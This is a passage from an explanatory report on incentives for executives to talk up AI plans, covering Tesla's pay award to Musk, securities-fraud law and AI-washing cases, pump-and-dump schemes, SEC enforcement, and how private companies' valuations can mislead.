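| AI saves $3 million | Compare costs with an estimate of what they would have been | Start with a generous estimate |
| Profit rises by $2 million | Read the audited accounts | Put off training and maintenance |

Goals that more closely match what shareholders want are less specific to AI. At a trucking company, for example, profit is the easiest goal to audit, but it could rise because fuel got cheaper. The number of people using the company's AI tools is easy to count, but it isn't why people buy the company's shares.

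Share awards can have the same problem. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite an earlier study by Bettis and colleagues, which found that 46% of the performance conditions on share awards depended on the share price and 23% on accounting figures. An executive can meet a share price condition by promoting the company, and an accounting condition by cutting investment.

### Tesla's award to Elon Musk

The largest award of this kind combines a share price condition with product targets. In September 2025 Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing driverless taxis and robots, granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, about 423.7 million shares, or roughly 12% of the company, in 12 equal portions. According to R&D World, each portion requires Tesla to reach both a market value and a product or profit target. The required market value rises from $2 trillion for the first portion to $8.5 trillion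 for the last. The product targets include 20 million vehicles in total, 10 million paid subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software and a million robotaxis in commercial use. For Musk to receive all the shares, Tesla would also have to raise its EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the falling value of its assets, from $13 billion to $400 billion, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Tesla shareholders approve 2025 CEO performance award*.

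A brief jump in Tesla's share price would not be enough for Musk to earn the shares, because the company's market value has to reach each step on both a 30-day and a six-month average. A share that jumped 582% for one day, as Allbirds did, then fell straight back would raise its six-month average by less than 5%. Musk's shares vest between 2033 and 2035, according to Stocktwits. IANS's *Tesla shareholders to vote on Musk board seat* (2026) adds that he must generally hold any shares he earns for five years.

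Musk still has reasons to promote Tesla's AI. Each tranche is about 1% of the company, so at a market value of $2 trillion the first would be worth roughly $20 billion. If Tesla's average value were stuck just below $2 trillion, a small rise would matter enormously to him. The market-value targets are also fixed in dollars, so a boom in all AI shares could lift Tesla past one of them. The product targets don't require the products to be profitable. Tesla could reach 10 million subscriptions by charging very little, although later tranches would become harder to earn if this hurt the share price or profits.

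A merger could remove several of the safeguards. Tesla is discussing one with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that Musk's payout could then depend on the deal price alone, without the product targets or the wait for six months of high share prices. The price would still have to be high enough, and because Musk also has a large stake in SpaceX, a generous price for Tesla could cost him money there. On December 3, 2026, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that the companies had made some progress but had no agreement and might never reach one, according to 金融界's *特斯拉股东批准2025年高管薪酬咨询性议案* (2026).

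Tesla's shareholders approved the award in November 2025, although the two main firms that advise investors on voting, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had recommended against it. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports 1.89 billion votes in favour and 565 million against, or 77% in favour. This looks more like shareholders choosing a risky contract than a board imposing one. But critics of the board can point out that Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs Tesla's pay committee, joined SpaceX's board in February 2026. Neither theory fits perfectly, since shareholders hoping to sell quickly to optimists would be unlikely to choose an award that vests in the 2030s.

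Tesla reported Musk's 2025 pay as $158.36 billion, but his realized pay for the year was zero. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026), $26.06 billion of the reported figure was for an interim award that later became void, and the rest was the estimated value of the performance award when it was granted. As of May 2026, Musk had not earned any of the performance award's 12 tranches. He was already one of Tesla's largest shareholders before the award and had every reason to want a higher share price, so we can't learn much from Tesla about how such awards change behaviour.

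Smartbird's award to Nadia Carlsten is much smaller but gives more frequent opportunities to sell. Most of it vests in quarterly portions of about 80,000 shares, each worth about $171,000 at the late October price of $2.14. If a portion vested on a morning like June 17, when the share price briefly rose by more than half, it would be worth at least $85,000 more. The temptation to seek a brief price rise is weak at first, because Carlsten has far more shares still to vest and would lose from a lasting fall in the price. It grows as the remaining portions run out, unless the board makes new awards. The contract creates this incentive, but that is not evidence that Carlsten has acted on it.

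### What executives' share sales can prove

If an executive promotes an AI plan and then sells shares, investors may reasonably wonder whether the executive believed in the plan, but they usually can't tell from the sale alone. Most executives have much of their wealth in one company, so selling some shares is wise whatever they think of its future. Many also sell shares to pay the tax they owe when shares vest.

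Two Allbirds executives sold small amounts of shares each quarter, both before and after the AI announcement, which may have been to cover tax. These sales would be useful evidence only if the executives had suddenly sold much more than usual, or had sold in April at several times the June price.

Executives can also schedule sales in advance under a 10b5-1 plan, named after the SEC rule that permits it. The executive sets the dates, amounts or prices while they have no inside information, and a broker then carries out the sales. In 2022 the SEC added a waiting period between adopting a plan and the first sale, which is at least 90 days for senior executives. If an executive adopts a plan in January and the shares soar on AI news in June, a planned sale in June doesn't show that the executive thought the price was too high.

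A plan to sell shares on a known date could tempt an executive to move good news towards that date, just as a vesting date can. According to Edmans and colleagues, a 2015 study by Fich, Parrino and Tran found no evidence that such plans lead to opportunistic timing. It would be more suspicious if an executive adopted a plan shortly before the company announced an AI project that the executive already knew about. The date the executive adopted the plan is therefore more informative than the date of the sale.

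Executives who don't sell any of their shares aren't necessarily sincere either. They may exaggerate because the company needs to sell new shares or because the board would fire a chief executive who let the price fall.

### Would different pay help?

Longer holding periods follow most directly from the theory. Bebchuk and Fried have proposed making executives hold their shares for the long term, and Britain's 2018 corporate governance code raised the recommended minimum from three years to five. The best evidence that this improves companies comes from a study by Flammer and Bansal, cited by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen. They examined votes on shareholders' proposals for more long-term pay, comparing proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Companies in the two groups should be much alike, so the vote is a likely cause of any later difference. Passing the proposals improved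 long-run performance.

If companies impose the wait by making shares take longer to vest, an executive who loses the job also loses the unvested shares. Laux has shown in a theoretical model that this can make executives more short-sighted, because they will do more to avoid being fired. A better rule lets the shares vest but forbids the executive to sell them for some years. The ban continues after the executive leaves the company, because otherwise one who expects the price to fall could resign in order to sell. Executives dislike having so much money tied up in one company, though, so they will probably ask for more pay.

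Clawbacks, which let a company take back pay it has already awarded, are of limited use against AI promotion. Since late 2023, American exchanges have required listed companies to recover some executive pay after correcting errors in their accounts. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not shares that vest only with time. The executive in the timeline who sold at $6 would keep the $1.8 million because the company's accounts were accurate. A company can write a broader policy, but its board would then have to decide whether an AI plan failed because of dishonesty or bad luck.

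Boards could also pay for measured results, at least for projects with a clear purpose. The trucking company could tie part of an award to what the AI system has saved after three years, measured against a cost estimate that someone other than the executive approved beforehand. That would reward choosing the $1 million route-planning software and give no one a reason to boast about the $10 million system. It would work less well for a company like Smartbird, whose whole business is new and has no earlier costs to compare with.

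The reforms companies would adopt voluntarily depend on why they chose short-term pay. If executives have too much influence over boards, shareholders should welcome longer holding periods and vote for them. If shareholders want a high price next year so that they can sell, they will vote against longer holding periods, and only a rule from a regulator or an exchange would protect the people who buy their shares.

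## When does promoting an AI plan become fraud?

The executive who sold at $6, before investors learned how little the AI system would save, may have broken no law if the announcement was accurate and the executive knew nothing important that investors didn't. The same sale could lead to prison if the executive had invented the system.

### How a pump-and-dump works

In a pump-and-dump, people who hold a share promote it with false or misleading claims and sell as the price rises. US prosecutors say this happened in 2025 at Ostin Technology Group, a Nasdaq-listed maker of display screens based in Nanjing. The Department of Justice charged two men with running the scheme, which it says made more than $100 million. AI played a part in the advertising, but the alleged fraud did not depend on an AI business plan. The account below comes from the prosecutors and the victims, not from a court's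 finding.

The promoters first need a large block of cheap shares. Buying them on the open market would push the price up before the promotion began. At Ostin, they allegedly took shares from the company in sham transactions. In one, they paid nothing for more than 70 million shares, according to The Dallas Express.

The promotion started on April 15, 2025, the day selected investors received their first discounted shares. Caixin's *A U.S.-Listed Chinese Microcap Sat at the Center of a $110 Million* (2026) describes AI-generated videos and adverts that impersonated Elon Musk, the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman and other well-known figures. People who clicked on the adverts on Facebook and Instagram ended up in WhatsApp groups.

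As victims buy, trading volume rises. The promoters need that volume because they can't sell millions of shares when hardly anyone is trading. Higher volume also makes the tip look sound to new buyers. The promoters then sell while urging everyone else to hold. InvestmentNews' *Shareholders accuse Ostin Technology of deepfake-driven $950M pump-and-dump scheme* reports that many Ostin investors were told to keep their shares until July 4. An investor who sold earlier would have competed with the promoters for buyers.

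The price collapses when the buying stops. On June 26 Ostin's shares fell from $9.40 to $0.55 in a single session. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are meant to sell automatically at a chosen price, but the shares fell too fast for the orders to work. The company lost over $950 million of market value, while the promoters made about $110 million. The loss was so much larger than the promoters' gain because nobody could have sold all the company's shares at $9.40.

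Lawful hype can go through similar stages. Suppose the invented trucking company truthfully announces that it is "embracing AI across the business" and then sells new shares.

| Stage | Pump-and-dump | Lawful hype |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap shares | Promoters quietly obtain a large block | The company files a public notice that it may sell new shares |
| Promotion | Promoters invent facts or endorsements and hide who they are | The company makes vague but true statements in its own name |
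| Rising volume | Promoters tell buyers to hold | Investors decide for themselves when to trade |
| Sale | Promoters sell in secret and keep the money | The company sells through a disclosed programme and keeps the money for the business |
| Collapse | The price falls when the promoters stop | The price falls when investors lose interest |

A buyer at the top may lose about as much whether or not the promotion was fraud, as Allbirds' shareholders found. Fraud depends on what the seller told the buyer and what the seller hid. Good news followed by a large sale is therefore not enough to prove a pump-and-dump. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a jury cleared the investment firm Armistice Capital and two executives. Investors had accused them of using false press releases about a vaccine to raise the share price of the drug company Vaxart.

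Cornerstone also counts ten shareholder suits alleging pump-and-dumps between November 2025 and June 2026, nine of them against companies based outside the United States. The median share price fall in the eight suits from 2026 was 85%. The theme of the promotion seems to matter little. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) reports that the SEC froze trading in 14 Asian companies over suspected schemes. One was QMMM, a digital marketing company whose shares had risen nearly 1,000% in under three weeks after it announced a cryptocurrency strategy.

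### The legal tests

The main American rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. An investor who sues under it has to prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about something important and intended to deceive, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

A statement can be literally true and still mislead. If the trucking company reports that AI "now produces routes for every truck" but leaves out that dispatchers redo most of them, investors will get the wrong idea. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) gives the example of BNY Mellon's investment adviser, which published no false statistic but paid $1.5 million over the impression it gave about how it had screened its funds.

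The statement must also be material, or important. The Supreme Court's test is whether a reasonable investor would very likely think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the trucking company's AI supplier will withdraw, which would cost the company $5 million. The expected loss is $2 million, a tenth of the company's $20 million value, so investors would want to know. A company worth $20 billion could probably keep quiet about the same risk, because the expected loss would be 0.01% of its value.

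Intent means that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Intent is often the hardest part to prove, because investors must set out strong evidence of it in their complaint, before they have a right to see the company's internal emails. Unusually large share sales by executives can help show intent, though less so if the executives arranged them in advance.

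Few investors read press releases, so courts usually presume that anyone who bought at the market price relied on the public information reflected in it. The presumption applies only if the share trades in a market efficient enough for prices to reflect news. This can be hard to prove for tiny, rarely traded companies, even though promotion moves their share prices most. A defendant can also try to show that a particular investor would have bought anyway, which might be true of someone who never believed the AI plan but hoped to resell the shares at a higher price.

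Finally, the deception must have caused the loss. Suppose a false claim lifts the trucking company's shares from $2 to $2.50, and an investor buys at that price. Later the company admits the truth and, on the same day, reports that it has lost a customer. The shares drop to $1.70. If the lie accounts for 50 cents of the 80-cent fall, the investor can recover only that 50 cents. Someone who bought at $2.50 and resold at $2.50 before the admission cannot recover anything, because the next buyer took the loss.

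The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, which makes its cases easier to win. Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes it easier for investors to sue over a false statement in the registration documents for a share sale, because they generally don't have to prove intent.

### Why vague optimism is usually safe

Courts call vague boasts puffery and usually dismiss fraud claims based on them, on the theory that no reasonable investor would pay much attention. Investors in large companies have responded better to concrete AI plans than to vague ones, which mostly supports this theory. It fits tiny companies less well during a boom, when a plan with few details can multiply the share price.

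A 1995 law protects companies from private lawsuits over a forecast if it came with meaningful, specific warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection doesn't apply to statements made in an initial public offering or to cases brought by the SEC.

Three sentences from the trucking company show how the tests work together.

| Test | "We are embracing AI across the business." | "We expect AI to save $3 million next year, but we have tested it on only 20 trucks." | "AI plans all our routes." (Dispatchers plan them.) |
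|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading? | Hard to show | No, if managers believe it and the test went well | Yes |
| Important? | Probably too vague | Yes, the saving is 15% of the company's value | Yes, if investors expect it to cut costs |
| Intent? | Little to prove | Only if managers knew the forecast was wrong | Likely, since managers know who plans the routes |
| Reliance and loss? | The claim will probably fail before this | Possible if the saving doesn't arrive | Yes, if the price falls when the truth comes out |
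| Likely result | Puffery | Protected forecast | Fraud |

Different facts could change these answers. If the company had just cancelled its only AI project, even "embracing AI" might mislead. If the test on 20 trucks had already failed, the warning would make things worse by presenting a known problem as only a possibility. According to *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026), investors made a similar allegation against The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. They allege that it described the risks of its AI platform in general terms after customers had already had trouble with it.

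Two court rulings show how judges have distinguished puffery from potential fraud. In a case about General Motors' driverless cars, the court dismissed some claims as puffery but let investors pursue the allegation that the company had misrepresented how much human oversight the cars needed. Another suit challenged a statement by GigaCloud, an online marketplace, that it used complex AI in its logistics. The court let that part of the suit proceed because the statement was specific and nine former employees contradicted it, describing manual calculations and a staff of at least 100, according to the Daily Journal.

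A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by saying less. Velikodny would remove that advantage by having the SEC treat any AI claim a company can't support as automatically material. This would make it easier to punish empty boasts by companies like Allbirds, but it would also cover thousands of statements that don't affect share prices.

### The main AI-washing cases

The SEC's first two AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers, not companies promoting their own shares. Delphia, based in Toronto, claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". It had no such system, according to Cohen, Beguiristain and colleagues (2025) in *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing*. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", but the SEC alleged that it did not use AI in its investment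 strategy. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*.

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that settled in January 2025, was listed on Nasdaq until September 2024, as Donahue notes. It promoted an AI product that took customers' orders. State of AI, again a weak source, reports the SEC's findings that another company had developed and owned the technology, and that humans had to step in far more often than Presto had suggested. The page calls this the first AI-washing action against a publicly traded company and says Presto paid no fine.

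Executives have faced harsher treatment for inventing results. Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors in its public offering that its AI had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC said no data supported the claim. The former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to Quinn Emanuel.

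iLearningEngines, which was also listed, fell much further. It lost 99% of its peak market value of $2.4 billion and filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. In April 2026 prosecutors charged its former chief executive and chief financial officer with lying about having customers, which allegedly inflated earnings by hundreds of millions of dollars, as Corso (2026), in *AI Co. Execs Faked Customers For Fraud Scheme, Feds Say*, reports.

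Other cases involve companies whose shares never traded on an exchange, such as the shopping start-up Nate. In August 2026 the SEC settled with another, GenesisAI, and its founder over alleged misrepresentations about revenue forecasts, valuation and customer demand (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million from the public through crowdfunding, according to Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors*.

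Several of these cases have little to do with whether the AI worked. GenesisAI and iLearningEngines allegedly misled investors about customers and revenue, as a company in any industry might. Prosecutors find such claims easier to disprove because they can check whether a customer exists, while experts can argue for years about whether software counts as AI.

### Enforcement under Paul Atkins

The SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, 22% fewer than a year earlier. That period included the last months of the previous administration. The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion in ordered payments, but $14.9 billion of that related to one old Ponzi scheme, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results, Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026).

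The decline continued in the six months to March 2026, when the SEC brought 92 new actions, according to Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026). Only five were against public companies or their subsidiaries, which Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026* reports as the fewest in the first half of any fiscal year for at least 16 years. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 probably explains part of the drop, and the enforcement director resigned in March.

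Policy also explains some of the low case count. When it announced its 2025 results, the SEC (2026) criticised its previous leaders for chasing headlines and high case counts. Its chair, Atkins, wants to concentrate on fraud, market manipulation and the individuals responsible. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes this approach as "quality over quantity". The SEC also points out that fraud cases can take two years or more to build, so today's low count doesn't prove that it is ignoring fraud.

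For AI promotion, this probably means the SEC will pursue outright fraud more and exaggeration less. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) reports that the SEC has set up a Retail Fraud Working Group to pursue pump-and-dumps, among other schemes. Velikodny expects a milder approach to ambiguous or aspirational claims. A company like Presto, which had a real product but overstated how well it worked, may therefore be less likely to face SEC action than it was in 2024.

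### What happens to shareholder suits

Shareholders can sue whether or not the SEC acts. In a class action, one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the company's shares during the alleged deception. Cornerstone counted 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the economic consulting firm CRA, uses a broader definition and finds 87 between 2021 and March 2026, including 21 in 2025.

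Investors alleged AI washing in fewer than half of CRA's cases (37 of 87). More often, in 67 cases, they alleged that the company had misled them about demand for its AI products or its ability to make money from them, which a company can do even if its technology is excellent. Shah and colleagues find AI washing in 65% of the 51 suits they count from 2020 to 2025, so the proportion depends heavily on how researchers sort the complaints.

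The losses in these suits can also be misleading. AI cases made up 13% of the class actions in the first half of 2026 but 73% of the market value lost, measured from each company's peak. Two suits account for about 92% of the AI losses.

Law360 (2025) concluded that investors' AI cases were no more likely than others to survive. In all nine early rulings, on suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025, the court dismissed at least part of the case. A suit that loses some claims can still continue with the rest, as the one against General Motors did. For all securities class actions resolved between 2016 and 2025, courts granted 62% of the motions to dismiss they decided and denied 38% at least in part, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026).

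Most settlements in AI suits have been small. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements by January 2026, with a median of about $4.1 million, compared with nearly $13 million for all securities class actions in recent years. The average was $33 million because the driverless truck company TuSimple paid $189 million; the other seven averaged about $10.7 million. Eight cases are too few to establish a typical amount, and larger cases may take longer to settle.

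Investors rarely recover most of what they lost. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the median settlement in Rule 10b-5 suits of all kinds was 5.4% of investors' estimated losses. The typical suit took 3.7 years to settle.

### Do the suits follow lies or falling prices?

Defence lawyers argue that a large fall in a company's share price often prompts a suit, and that investors' lawyers then search the company's old statements for something to call a lie. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) suggests that investors' lawyers are taking advantage of the pressure on companies to look like leaders in AI. Shah and colleagues also describe law firms watching for falls in AI companies' share prices.

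Investors must show a loss to sue, so a lie that never hurts the share price won't produce a suit, but an honest company may well face one if its shares halve. In the first half of 2026, the median share price fall at the end of the alleged deception was 23%, the largest in 14 years. If AI shares become more volatile and more companies talk about AI, the number of AI suits will rise even if managers are as honest as before.

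The market value of Upstart, an online lender that uses AI to judge borrowers, fell about 95% from a peak of $30.3 billion. Investors allege that the company exaggerated how automated its system was and how well it could cope with changes in the economy. But interest rates were also rising steeply, which would have hurt even a lender that had made no claims about AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the alleged exaggeration.

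Still, investors may learn from a price fall that they were misled. Richtech Robotics announced a partnership with Microsoft on January 27, 2026, according to the suit against it, and two days later an article reported Microsoft's denial. The number of suits is a poor measure of how common AI fraud is, because it includes weak cases and misses undiscovered lies. Rulings on specific claims, such as the one on GigaCloud's logistics, are better evidence, though they only allow a case to continue.

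### How China handles fashionable themes

Chinese regulators use the phrase "riding hot topics" for companies that attach themselves to a popular theme to lift their shares. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges can send such a company a letter with detailed questions, and it normally has to publish its answers. An exchange might ask the trucking company how many people work on its AI system, what it has spent and how much revenue it expects. If the company has no staff, spending or expected revenue to report, investors find out within days or weeks, and nobody has to prove fraud.

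This would help most with vague announcements, which American courts tend to dismiss as puffery. But it can't help investors who bought on the first day, and a company's answers can also be vague. Under China's Securities Law, a company that makes false or misleading disclosures can be fined 1 million to 10 million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $1.4 million), and the individuals responsible can be fined up to half as much. These fines are small compared with what a company can raise during a boom.

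### Are the penalties large enough to deter fraud?

A penalty deters a company that thinks only about money if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. When the trucking company raised $10 million at $6 a share instead of $2, its existing owners gained $5.7 million at the new investors' expense. If a lie had raised the price, a settlement of $4.1 million would leave the owners ahead even if they were certain to pay it. If the chance of paying were one in four, the penalty would have to be about $23 million to deter them, which is more than the business was worth before the lie.

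A small company can't pay that much. The investors it cheated now own 14% of its shares, so they would bear part of any fine. Insurance often covers settlements, but a company caught lying still has to pay legal fees and finds it hard to raise money again.

Punishing individuals avoids the problem of a company too poor to pay. Securities fraud can carry up to 20 years in prison, and even a much shorter sentence would deter many executives from committing it for the $1.2 million that the trucking company's chief executive could gain by selling at $6. Atkins' emphasis on individuals therefore makes sense if the SEC and prosecutors bring enough cases for executives to take the risk seriously. Recovering the money is harder. When the Department of Justice announced the charges in the Ostin case, it had seized nearly $10 million, about 9% of the alleged profits.

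At a large company, the gain from talking up AI is usually too small to be worth risking a lawsuit, let alone prison. The temptation is much greater at a tiny company that needs money and might see its share price triple. Its managers may not need to lie, though, since a vague but true announcement can have the same effect with almost no legal risk.

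## Do privately held companies escape the pressure?

A vague announcement can triple a tiny company's share price only because the public can buy the shares that morning. If the invented trucking company were private, its shares wouldn't trade on an exchange, so there would be no daily price for an AI plan to move. Its managers would also have no quarterly earnings call on which to promote the plan. Shareholders who disliked the plan couldn't easily sell, so they would have more reason to question it.

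A private company may still need to raise money, and investors have to agree on its value each time it does. It may pay employees in shares or options, and its owners often hope to sell it one day. How much pressure this creates depends on who the owners are.

| | Family firm | Company owned by private equity | Venture-backed start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main owners | The people who run it | A fund that bought it, often with borrowed money | Founders, employees and several venture funds |
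| Usual source of new money | Profits and bank loans | Loans and the fund | New shares |
| Whom an AI plan has to impress | Mostly the owners themselves | The next buyer | Investors in the next funding round |

Most private companies resemble the family firm. *Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2011) reports that only 0.08% of America's 6 million companies were listed in 2007, and that venture funds had backed only about 4,000. In a 2003 survey, the controlling shareholder managed 83% of the larger private companies. Such an owner has little reason to build a wasteful AI system for show, because they would bear much or all of the loss. But nobody can stop a sole owner from building one out of fascination with AI.

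A private equity fund can see the accounts of a company it owns and dismiss the managers, so the managers can't easily fool the fund. But the fund usually plans to sell the company within several years, so it too can gain from a convincing AI plan. If buyers pay ten times annual profit for trucking companies, persuading them that AI will add $500,000 to a company's annual profit raises its sale price by $5 million. Buyers normally examine a company closely before paying, which should expose an invented system but may not expose an optimistic forecast. There is little evidence on how often private equity owners promote AI plans this way.

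Among private companies, venture-backed start-ups have to win over investors most often. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) reports that they typically issue a new class of shares every 12 to 24 months. A start-up that spends $2 million a month and has $24 million in the bank must persuade someone to invest within a year or shut down.

### Do private companies invest differently?

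If market pressure distorts managers' decisions, private companies should invest differently from similar listed ones. Asker and colleagues compared American companies of the same size and industry, and found that private ones invested nearly 10% of their assets a year, while listed ones invested 4%. Private companies also increased their investment more when new opportunities arose. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, a later version of the paper covering 2001 to 2011, found that their investment responded about four times as strongly as that of listed companies.

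Asker and colleagues attribute the gap to short-sightedness, because it depended on how strongly share prices in an industry responded to news about profits. Where prices didn't respond, listed and private companies reacted to opportunities about equally. The 2011 version also followed companies that raised no money when they went public and listed only so that their owners could sell shares. These companies reacted more to opportunities in the five years before listing than afterwards. This is good evidence that something about being listed matters, though owners may choose to sell just as a company's growth is slowing.

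Natural gas producers show the opposite pattern. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) studied 74,670 American gas projects, for which private and listed companies had similar costs, technology and selling prices. When gas prices changed, private companies adjusted their drilling 60% less than listed ones. After discoveries of shale gas, which is expensive to extract, listed companies increased drilling in the affected counties by 80.5%, while private companies didn't increase it. Private owners sold their shale tracts to listed companies 63% of the time and to other private companies 5% of the time.

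The likely reason is access to money from outside investors. Listed producers raised the equivalent of 15% of their assets from these investors in years when gas prices were high, and 6% when prices were low. Gilje and Taillard found evidence against the explanation that listed companies were simply drilling too much. Those companies drilled more than private ones only when wells were most profitable, and their shares rose when they bought gas assets from private owners.

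*The Long and the Short of It*, a study of US corporate tax returns, also found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Companies devoted more of their investment to research after going public, and less after going private. Kawano, Patel and Rao (2018) summarise the study in *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?*

But more research spending doesn't guarantee more ambitious research. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared technology companies that went public with others that applied to do so but withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research was going badly, so the paper used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each application. A company is more likely to withdraw if the index falls, whatever the quality of its research. Among companies that applied in the same year, this comes close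 to choosing at random which ones go public.

Going public reduced the novelty of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but didn't change the number of patents. Andrews (2013) adds that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and that the patents of those who stayed fell 48% in quality. The newly listed companies partly made up for this by buying companies with better patents than the ones they now produced.

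Bernstein found some evidence that managers became more cautious because they feared for their careers. The decline was larger where the chief executive did not also chair the board, and so had less protection from outside investors. But a company may also apply for more conventional patents because it now has the money to turn its earlier inventions into products.

These results can all be true, because a listing can supply money for expensive projects while making managers less willing to try unusual ones. Investors may also find gas drilling easy to judge, since anyone can look up the price of gas and work out whether more wells make sense. An AI developer needs a lot of capital, like a shale driller, but outsiders will find its research much harder to judge.

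None of these studies measured how companies promote themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about AI announcements. Asker and colleagues' comparison is also weak evidence about AI start-ups, because most of the private companies in it had neither venture investors nor plans to go public. Bernstein's companies are a closer match, but the ones that stayed private had just tried to sell shares to the public, so they too had faced investors' expectations.

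### What a $1 billion valuation means

A start-up without a daily share price is best known for its valuation in the latest funding round, which becomes the most familiar measure of its success. Suppose an AI start-up has 90 million ordinary shares, and a new investor pays $100 million for another 10 million shares at $10 each. The investor now owns 10% of the company, and newspapers multiply $10 by all 100 million shares and report a valuation of $1 billion.

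But the new shares have better terms than the old ones. When the company is sold, venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the price is high, they can give up that right and take their percentage of the proceeds instead.

| Sale price of the company | New investor receives | Other owners receive | Value of an ordinary share |
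|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | Nothing | $0 |
| $300 million | $100 million | $200 million | $2.22 |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | $10 |
| $1.6 billion | $160 million | $1.44 billion | $16 |

Suppose the first and last outcomes are equally likely and the others won't happen. The new investor will receive $100 million on average, so $10 a share is a fair price for the new shares. An ordinary share is worth only $8 on average, and the whole company is worth $820 million. The $1 billion headline valuation is 22% too high, even though the investor paid a fair price and nobody lied.

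Gornall and Strebulaev built a more realistic model of the same deal, in which the company may be sold or go public at any time and at many possible prices. They also included an earlier investor and options that the company had not yet granted. In this model, a company with a headline value of $1 billion was worth $771 million. Giving the new investor stronger rights widened the gap.

| What the new investor is promised | How far the headline exceeds the company's value |
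|---|---|
| Its money back in a sale, on equal terms with the earlier investor | 30% |
| Its money back in a sale, before anyone else | 36% |
| Its money back even if the company goes public at a low price | 56% |
| Twice its money back in a sale | 94% |

Gornall and Strebulaev then applied the model to 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations exceeded the model's estimates by an average of 50% in the 2017 draft and 48% in the 2019 revision. In the draft, almost half of the unicorns were worth less than $1 billion by the model's estimate.

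These percentages don't measure hype, because the model assumes that the newest investor paid a fair price for the shares and the rights attached to them. If excitement about AI made that investor overpay, the company is worth even less than the model implies. The contracts also predate the AI boom. An AI start-up with several investors competing to fund it may not have to promise them much, and its headline valuation would then be closer to what investors think it is worth.

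Offering new investors better terms can also raise a company's reported valuation while its real value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back, and its reported valuation rose by 36%. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its real value had fallen by 67%. They point out that SpaceX may have offered these terms because it had trouble raising money during the financial crisis, rather than because it wanted an impressive valuation.

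Employees are among the people most likely to be misled. In October 2014 the payments company Square sold shares with special protections for $15.46 each, giving it a headline value of $6 billion. Around the same time it gave employees options with an exercise price of $9.11. Many employees value their options by subtracting the exercise price from the price investors paid, which here gives about $6.35 per option. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated $2.85. Square went public 13 months later at $9 a share, so anyone who exercised an option and sold the share at that price would have lost 11 cents. The protected investors received $93 million of extra shares to make up for the low price.

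### Who gains from a higher valuation?

A higher valuation lets a private company raise the same amount of money by selling a smaller stake, as a higher share price does for a listed company. It can also benefit funds that invested earlier, because venture and mutual funds commonly revalue all their shares in a company at the price of the latest round, even when those shares lack the rights given to the newest investor.

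Suppose a venture fund bought 10 million of the AI start-up's ordinary shares at $2 each. After the new round at $10, it reports that its $20 million investment has grown to $100 million, although the shares are worth $80 million and nobody has offered to buy them. The fund's managers can show this gain to pension funds and other clients when they raise their next fund. If they raise $500 million and charge 2% a year, they earn $10 million a year in fees, even if the start-up later fails.

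Clients may not believe these figures. In a survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, 91% of venture capitalists themselves thought unicorns were overvalued. But managers may still feel they have to report large gains, because if clients assume every fund inflates its figures, a fund that reports cautious ones will look worse than it is, as an honest company does in Stein's model of boosted profits.

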